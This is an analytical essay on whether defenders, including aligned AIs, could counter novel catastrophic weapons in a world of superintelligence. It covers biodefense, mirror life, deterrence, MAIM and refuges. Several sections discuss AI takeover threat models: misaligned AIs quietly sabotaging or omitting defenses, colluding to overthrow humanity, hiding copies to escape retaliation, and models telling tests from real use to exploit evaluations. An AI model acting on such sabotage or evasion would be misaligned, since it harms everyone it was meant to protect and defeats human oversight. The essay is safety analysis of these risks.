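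A stable average balance between offense and defense is also little comfort if one temporary swing toward offense can be fatal. Many societies disappeared because a neighbor had a decisive advantage for a few years. If a swing had ended civilization, nobody would be left to study the historical record. An AI also might not have to defend itself against its own weapon, if the weapon harms only living things and the AI no longer needs people to maintain its hardware.

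One critic also argued that the worst wars have been getting deadlier, but partly backed down after a commenter pointed out that a handful of extreme wars can't establish a trend. Overall, Tabarrok's evidence seems a good reason to doubt that AI will make ordinary attacks overwhelm ordinary defenses, but it is much less relevant to a single new method that works once.

### Defenders who hold back

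The calculations so far assume that defenders use the capability they have. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects good AGIs to fail in many scenarios, partly because people won't trust them enough and responsible owners will be reluctant to use them aggressively. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem. The options he considers more likely to work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or letting friendly AGIs defend the world without human control.

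His concern about trust is hard to dismiss, because a government should hesitate to give an AI the power to enter computers or run factories before it has evidence that the AI is aligned. But waiting for approval delays the defenders without delaying a rogue AI, and so do the legal limits that otto.barten and Martin describe.

In the discussion of his essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that an AI that can build factories that build more factories could expand exponentially. He fears that the worst actor will be the first to do this without restraint, because better people will hesitate to turn the Moon or the Earth over to military production. Suppose a rogue starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and doubles them every month, while everyone else together doubles theirs every three months. The rogue would catch up in about ten months.

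A commenter on the essay replied that both sides can grow exponentially and doubted that offense has such a strong advantage outside biotechnology. That seems right if defenders notice the attacker's expansion and expand too, and ten months of building factories would be rather visible. Herd himself said that the real dynamics were unknown and needed more careful thought.

Many defenders are weak. Murphy and Stone distinguish a few leading companies, which invest heavily in security, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff. In a survey by the British government, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Such companies have got by largely because skilled criminals were too few to attack them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection,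 and they think many companies will invest more only after serious losses.

Zhuo and colleagues make the same point as Bianco about cheap failures, but in terms of profit. An attack is worth trying if

chance of success × payoff > cost of an attempt.

If an attack pays $10,000 and a human team costs $5,000 per attempt, it has to work more than half the time to be profitable. If an AI agent costs $5 per attempt, it has to work only more than once in 2,000 attempts. This calculation applies to theft much more than to weapons of mass destruction, but organizations with lagging defenses include hospitals and suppliers of important equipment, so an attacker could use them to reach something more dangerous.

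Developers who can build a defense may not do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be catastrophic, asked in 2025 where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He argued that if defensive AI always stays ahead, somebody should have built such an AI beforehand.

### Is a six-month lag fatal?

Much of the disagreement about rival superintelligences is over how long the second-best system can trail the best and still protect people from it. Two AI forecasters disagreed about this in 2025 while discussing the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI gains the trust of a company and the US government, then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had objected that better protection, such as air filters, could make such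 an attack much harder.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a rival aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared the right countermeasures. But he thinks takeoff would be so fast that a six-month lead is probably too big to overcome. The leader could think of a strategy the other side had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months.

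Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a six-month lag is tolerable because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years, as would rolling out AI across the economy. If that lag is tolerable, the world might survive even if only one developer solves alignment, which Davidson sees as a reason not to merge all AGI projects into one.

How much a six-month lag matters depends on the rate of progress. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete unaided, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. Progress may well have sped up since. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a roughly similar rate for programming, where AI agents could reliably complete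 some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every eight months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a system six months behind can. If AI were doing the research and progress were ten times faster, six months would contain 7.5 doublings, and the leader could handle tasks about 180 times as long as the other system could. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, or how much an advantage in task length would help in a conflict. But this is how Kokotajlo can regard six months as an enormous gap, though it would be modest at today's pace.

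Davidson's reply is strongest for attacks that need a lot of construction. If the leader needs two years to build robots and power stations, a defender six months behind has plenty of time to prepare for the threat as it stands today, though the leader keeps improving too. The reply is weaker for a pathogen, which might need one laboratory and a few weeks. Slow physical rollout then hurts defenders more, because they have to install equipment in every building. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors by then. This is plausible only if people have decided to install them and the second strongest AI is on their side.

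### Defenders that share a flaw

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects that Buterin's protections would themselves come from AI. If the best AIs are misaligned and allied with one another, they can fail to invent the crucial defense or design it poorly. Having many developers might not help much. Demski expects even hundreds of companies to train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs could turn out misaligned in similar ways.

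Similar training can also help the defender, since AIs that think alike tend to find the same flaws. An aligned defender that closely resembles the attacker is useful because it can anticipate the attack. But if similar training also gives the defenders the attacker's goals, they are useless however well they understand the attack.

Davidson thinks sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts proposed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

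Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, and compares it to how the public judges AI companies today. Outside experts could list the ten best steps to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and a company might be taking none of them. Some people would call that suspicious, but others would find innocent explanations, and there would be no consensus to act. An AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop its own takeover.

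The researcher Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's employees have much more control over their AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. He thought it would make a substantial difference if the whole company wanted these defenses. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few lower-level employees who didn't. So their remaining disagreement is largely about whether people will be suspicious enough to check.

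Davidson's test also seems less useful the more superhuman the AI is. Experts can only notice that an AI has left something out if they already know about it, so they would miss a missing defense against a method no human has thought of. These are the methods against which they most need the AI's help.

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant suggested that one of them might prefer a deal with humans, who could offer it a larger share than its rivals would. Others replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or tell whether the AI meant to keep it.

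### AI agents on both sides

Some computer security contests test attack and defense together. Each team gets a copy of the same vulnerable software and must keep its own copy secure and running while trying to break into the others'. In 2016, DARPA held such a contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, for seven fully automatic systems. Each system's score depended on whether its programs still worked properly, whether rivals broke into them, and how many rivals it broke into. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams and came last.

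Language models have since made the contestants much more capable. In 2025, the developers of CAI, an open-source framework for security agents, ran 23 contests between AI agents that attacked and defended at the same time. The results depended on what counted as a successful defense:

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
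| Defender patches a flaw and the service stays available | 23.9% |
| Defender also prevents every intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders were clearly ahead by the loosest standard, but there was no statistically significant difference between defense and attack by either of the stricter ones. The strictest standard is closest to the detect-and-counter condition, because a defender of civilization has to keep everything running and stop every attack. However, 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side, and agents with more time or better models might get quite different results.

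Most other tests measure attack and defense separately. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best scores AI agents had achieved by early 2026. The scores ranged from 0.2 to 54.5 percent on four tests of generating attacks, and were 22.3 and 78.8 percent on two tests of repairing software. Newer models have made these numbers out of date. The more basic problem is that scores varied so much between tests of the same skill that the difference between an attack score and a defense score reflects how hard the tests are more than which side would win.

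The side that is ahead with today's models may not stay ahead. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about software, the advantage can move toward attackers for several generations of models and then move back toward defenders. A contest at one level of capability cannot show how far away that turning point is. Researchers would have to repeat the same contest with successive models, on software with a known number of flaws, and see whether the number of flaws that only attackers find begins to fall.

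Some lessons probably carry over. A superhuman defender will still have to avoid breaking the systems it protects, and their owners will still have to install its patches. An AI's behavior is much less certain to carry over. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore defend well in a contest but behave differently when it would gain from letting an attack through.

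Biology, where attackers may have the largest advantage, also has no equivalent of these contests. Software teams can restore their machines after each loss, but nobody can safely let one AI design real pathogens while another tries to stop them. The contest could be simulated safely, but a simulation contains only the biology that its programmers already understand.

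## Defenses that work without early detection

Nobody can safely test whether superhuman defenders would catch a new pathogen in time, so it matters a lot whether they have to catch it at all. Detecting and countering a new weapon is one way to survive it. People can also make themselves harder to harm before any attack, keep attackers from getting the weapon, deter them from using it, or prepare so that enough people survive to rebuild. Most of these defenses still need some detection.

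### Making people harder to harm

Passive defenses, such as filtered air, don't require defenders to notice or recognize an attack, because they are already in place when it begins. But defenders have to pay for them and install them nearly everywhere beforehand, against threats they can describe only roughly.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) estimates how much such defenses could do against the scenario's biological attack, in which an AI releases a dozen pathogens that silently infect almost everyone before it triggers them. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029.

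Buterin wants to combine three measures against airborne disease. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut its spread fourfold. With tests running constantly in the background, people could learn within hours that they were infected, and he thinks prompt quarantine would cut the spread another threefold. Even a crude general boost to the immune system might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. The three factors multiply to 18, and Buterin gives a range of about 10 to 20.

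Measles is among the most contagious diseases known. In a population without immunity, each case infects roughly 15 others. Buterin's factors would change that as follows:

| Measures in place | Cut in transmission | People each case infects | New cases in the fifth round, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | About 760,000 |
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 3.75 | About 740 |
| Cleaner air and immune boost | 6 times | 2.5 | About 98 |
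| Buterin's low estimate | 10 times | 1.5 | About 8 |
| All three measures | 18 times | 0.83 | Fewer than 1 |
| Buterin's high estimate | 20 times | 0.75 | Fewer than 1 |

An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Buterin says the combined measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but for measles this is true only in the upper half of his range for how much they would reduce transmission. After a tenfold reduction, each measles case would still infect 1.5 others, and in the standard epidemic model about 58 percent of people would eventually catch the disease if nobody did anything more.

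The factor of three for testing isn't really passive either, because it requires a test that recognizes the infection and people who then stay at home. Without testing, each case infects 2.5 others, which is about as contagious as the original COVID-19 virus. The passive measures would still gain a lot of time, because a thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half rounds of infection instead of two and a half. That makes early detection easier, but a disease this contagious still requires it.

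If half of all transmission happened in homes without clean air, the fourfold cut would shrink to 1.6-fold, and each case would infect about two others even with all three measures. Slowing the spread also doesn't protect the people whom the attacker infects directly. If each case infects 0.83 others, an attacker who infects a million people causes about six million cases before the outbreak ends.

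The individual factors are rough guesses, and Buterin calls his arguments speculative. He also says his biological defenses do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). He thinks neither could wipe people out as suddenly as the attack in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. The scientists who have studied mirror life most closely disagree with him about it.

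Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't promise an easy victory. His plan requires that the hostile AI not control all the local forces that provide physical security, not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and not control information so completely that nobody wants a defense.

He expects software to become very secure once developers can use AI to find flaws before release. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario's bad ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He concedes that a real attack would probably be messier than the one he helped write.

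Buterin sums up his approach as doing more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down the wolves. Hunting every potential attacker would require a dominant power with surveillance everywhere, which a world of several powers does not have. If such a system existed, a powerful AI might take it over and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo also prefers armor where possible, but he thinks people sometimes have to hunt. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone good enough body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned.

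His comparison to policing is a good one, but the police usually start looking for a murderer after a death, and society survives the delay. If one attack could kill billions, the police would have to find the attacker first.

These defenses also require political will. In the comments on Kokotajlo's reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses. The US government did order a pause in federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, but no country has rebuilt its indoor air systems.

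### Stopping the weapon at its source

If defenders can keep attackers from getting a weapon, they don't need a way to counter it. They still have to act before attackers get the weapon, but they have more time than they would after an attack began. They also have to know what to withhold or whom to watch.

Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to control because they all need fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control advanced AI chips similarly, by tracking them and keeping them from rogue actors. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to reliably slow dangerous AI, though he expects military organizations to push hard for exemptions.

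Controls on chips have a big advantage against novel methods because they limit the research behind any new weapon, so defenders don't have to guess what the weapon will be. But better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and in a world with many superintelligences, many actors already have the chips they need.

Controls on materials work only if somebody knows which materials matter. If nobody does, defenders have to watch people instead. Bostrom suggests this might require a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers if the wearer seems to be preparing something terrible.

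Bostrom concedes that such a system would be extremely intrusive and that a despot could abuse it. He also considers building it in advance and switching it on only after someone discovers a black ball. He writes that this would be dangerous too, even if nobody intended to switch it on.

The panopticon would work best against his "easy nukes", since officers would know to look for glass, metal and a battery. They would be much less likely to recognize preparations for a method nobody had thought of. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have to deal with about 8,000 innocent people daily. The tags people wear also wouldn't monitor AIs, so the authorities would need to watch computers just as closely.

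### Mirror bacteria

Prevention can work without surveillance if people identify a danger years before anyone can build it. Scientists are trying to prevent mirror bacteria this way. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

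In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argues that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the defenses of people, animals and plants, because immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm mirror bacteria either.

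The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the scientists had started out skeptical, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

Adamala and colleagues considered new antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria, and concluded that these could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the living world. If they are right, early detection would not be enough. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly describes protecting humans as extremely difficult and protecting every affected species as probably impossible.

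The scientists therefore want to stop attempts to create mirror life long before any succeed. They recommend that funders refuse to support these attempts, that authorities prevent the production of some key components, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of some materials. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* includes a dissent from the biochemist Andrew Ellington, who expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones. A workshop at the US National Academies heard differing views and found significant evidence missing. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that it is less certain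 the bacteria would evade the immune system. Researchers could test parts of that question with mirror molecules, without making a living cell.

The warning has changed what funders and official bodies say. Ireland reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The United Nations University describes a 2026 brief in which the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high". Scientists and regulators also met in Singapore on September 28, according to KZ24's news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

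But there was no moratorium in February 2026, and no binding international ban seems to have followed. Most of the restraint is voluntary, which is enough for scientists who accept the warning. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* objects that deliberation among legitimate researchers does little about people who want to cause a catastrophe. Some of the scientists behind the warning agree, writing in Think Global Health that once the technology exists, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor.

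In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable warning signs, so governments cannot plan to tighten the rules as the danger gets closer. They recommend that the United States work with China and other scientific powers and commit never to create mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is trying to.

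Mirror life is easier to give up than most new weapons would be. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) point out that it does not exist yet and appears to have few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons were already in use when experts raised the alarm, and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Governments would find it much harder to give up a technology that cured diseases or won wars.

There is also plenty of time, since the scientists thought in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away. James Smith, who directs a fund that studies the issue, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that people estimate creating it would cost $500 million to $1 billion. But superhuman AI could reduce the time and the cost by doing much of the research.

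Even so, the warning came partly by luck. Scientists raised the danger in *Science* in 1992, but nobody assessed it thoroughly for about 30 years. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Around that time, someone at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested looking into the risks, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that ordinary research would probably have led to mirror life if nobody had raised concerns.

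A public warning can also give attackers the idea. Kalra and colleagues think someone might pursue mirror life because they wrongly believe it would make a controllable weapon. They still favor openness, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and secrecy would make countries suspicious of each other. That reasoning is weaker for a method that only one superintelligence has thought of. If it publishes a warning, defenders can prepare for the method, but any attacker can also start preparing to use it.

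### Making attackers afraid of being caught

Late detection can still deter attackers if they are likely enough to be caught. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed a version of this idea for cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants in a protocol follow its rules or that they will do anything to break it. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught, such as a company that would lose its customers if its cheating were discovered.

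Their protocols do not always prevent cheating. They guarantee that honest participants catch a cheater with at least some probability ε, called the deterrence factor. If G is what the cheater gains by getting away with it and L is what it loses if caught, cheating does not pay when

ε × L > (1 − ε) × G.

If getting caught is nine times as bad for an attacker as success is good, a detection rate above 10 percent is enough to make an attempt not worthwhile. Defenders can therefore deter all attempts even if they would miss most of them.

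This assumes that a caught cheater gains nothing. If defenders identify an attacker only after the damage, it keeps its gain, so the requirement becomes

ε × L > G.

In the same example, the detection rate needed for deterrence rises only from 10 to about 11 percent. The difference is much larger when the punishment is mild. If L equals G, a detection rate above 50 percent deters a cheater who gains nothing when caught, but no detection rate deters one who keeps the gain. For a weapon of mass destruction, ε has to include the chances of successful attribution and punishment as well as detection.

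Seth Herd thinks a superintelligence could make L very small. Commenting on an essay that defends a stable multipolar world, he objects that such arguments assume people will survive the attack, the culprit can be punished, and all activity happens in a limited area that everyone can monitor. A superintelligence might first move some of its assets underground or into space, where rivals couldn't watch them, and build more there. It would then have little reason to fear retaliation that couldn't destroy it or its backups.

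Herd's argument is weaker for an AI that needs a lot of equipment to survive, and stronger for one that needs only a few hidden copies of itself and some way to run them later. Herd thinks a balance of power might hold between less advanced AIs if they agreed to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between states, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Each state should hold back from such a bid because it expects its rivals to respond this way.

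The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival has the means to attack. MAIM therefore doesn't require the victim to survive a first strike. Defenders also don't have to recognize a novel weapon, because they look for the AI project that might invent it. A data center full of AI chips is much easier to find than a small laboratory.

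Rivals' AI progress may still be too hard to observe for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, since a new algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come too fast for spies to report, that the work is spread over many laboratories, and that spying could cause a crisis, particularly if it helped one side steal the other's technology.

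A government that misses a rival's breakthrough may become unable to resist that rival, but it may also start a war if it mistakes a stockpile of chips for cloud computing for a bid for dominance. If it thinks losing the race would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage, it should attack whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is about to win is above 2 percent, even though nearly all attacks made at that threshold could be mistakes.

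In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to discuss their red lines, allow some inspection, and agree on small steps of escalation before large ones. They also point out that the biggest data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground. AI Frontiers published both sides of this exchange, and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief.

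The critic David Abecassis argues that once AIs do all the research on their successors, they could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that defies the threat loses only the project it would have given up by obeying, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

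In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the victim of sabotage could reliably identify the culprit and retaliate, as nuclear powers can. This objection seems weak because MAIM works even if the victim never learns who did it. Arnold's objection about poor visibility is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that poor visibility would make any AI race dangerous, but that doesn't help states see more. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in the summer of 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would have seen far less.

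MAIM is also mainly a plan for the period before superintelligence. It is meant to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. If several powers already have superintelligences, there is no monopoly left to prevent, and any of those systems might invent the weapon.

### Surviving after everything else fails

Humanity may be able to recover even from an attack that kills most people, if enough survive to rebuild. Refuges aim to protect only some people, which means accepting a terrible loss of life outside them. They also reverse the defender's dilemma, because the attacker has to succeed against every refuge. If 20 refuges each have an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 88 percent.

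Isolation has worked against disease before. In November 1918, a ship brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there died of the disease. However, he had heard about the pandemic from abroad, and a refuge that closes only after a warning still depends on someone detecting the threat.

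A refuge that is always closed doesn't depend on early warning, but few people would want to live in one. Submarine crews come close to living this way, since they spend months at sea. However, someone may bring a disease aboard if it can spread without symptoms for longer than that. New arrivals at a refuge would have to stay in quarantine for longer than an infection can remain hidden, and nobody knows how long that is for a novel pathogen.

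The researcher Nick Beckstead examined the case for purpose-built refuges in 2015 and was fairly skeptical. Governments already have bunkers and submarines, and some communities are very remote, so a new refuge helps only in a disaster that kills everyone in those places but spares the refuge. Large islands may be more useful because they have farms, industry and millions of people. In a study of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest.

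An isolated country would soon need things it normally imports. Stockpiles of food, fuel, spare parts and good face masks help in many disasters, including unforeseen ones, while a stockpile of vaccines helps only against diseases that somebody expected.

For computers, the equivalent of a refuge is a machine with no network connection. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped nearly all the servers that the shipping company Maersk used to manage access to its network. One copy of the data survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server there, and Maersk used it to rebuild. Buterin mentions a fictional example from *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship except those without networks. He thinks ordinary software can become secure enough that people won't have to depend on disconnected machines.

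Disconnecting computers from networks doesn't fully protect them. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on USB drives. Backups can also contain malicious code that nobody noticed when they were made.

Settlements on other planets would be even more isolated. A journey to Mars takes more than half a year, so most infections would become apparent on the way. But malicious software could arrive by radio in about 3 to 22 minutes. A settlement that relied on Earth for medicines and machine parts would eventually die out even if it survived the original attack. Buterin lists backups on Mars among ideas he calls full science fiction.

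All of these refuges are much less useful against an enemy that keeps looking for survivors. A pathogen can't search for bunkers, but in *AI 2027* the AI sends drones to kill the few people left in bunkers and submarines. Because the same AI hunts for all of them, their chances of survival are no longer independent. Refuges protect best against an accident or an attacker who dies in the attack, and least against a superintelligence that survives and tries to eliminate anyone who could oppose it.
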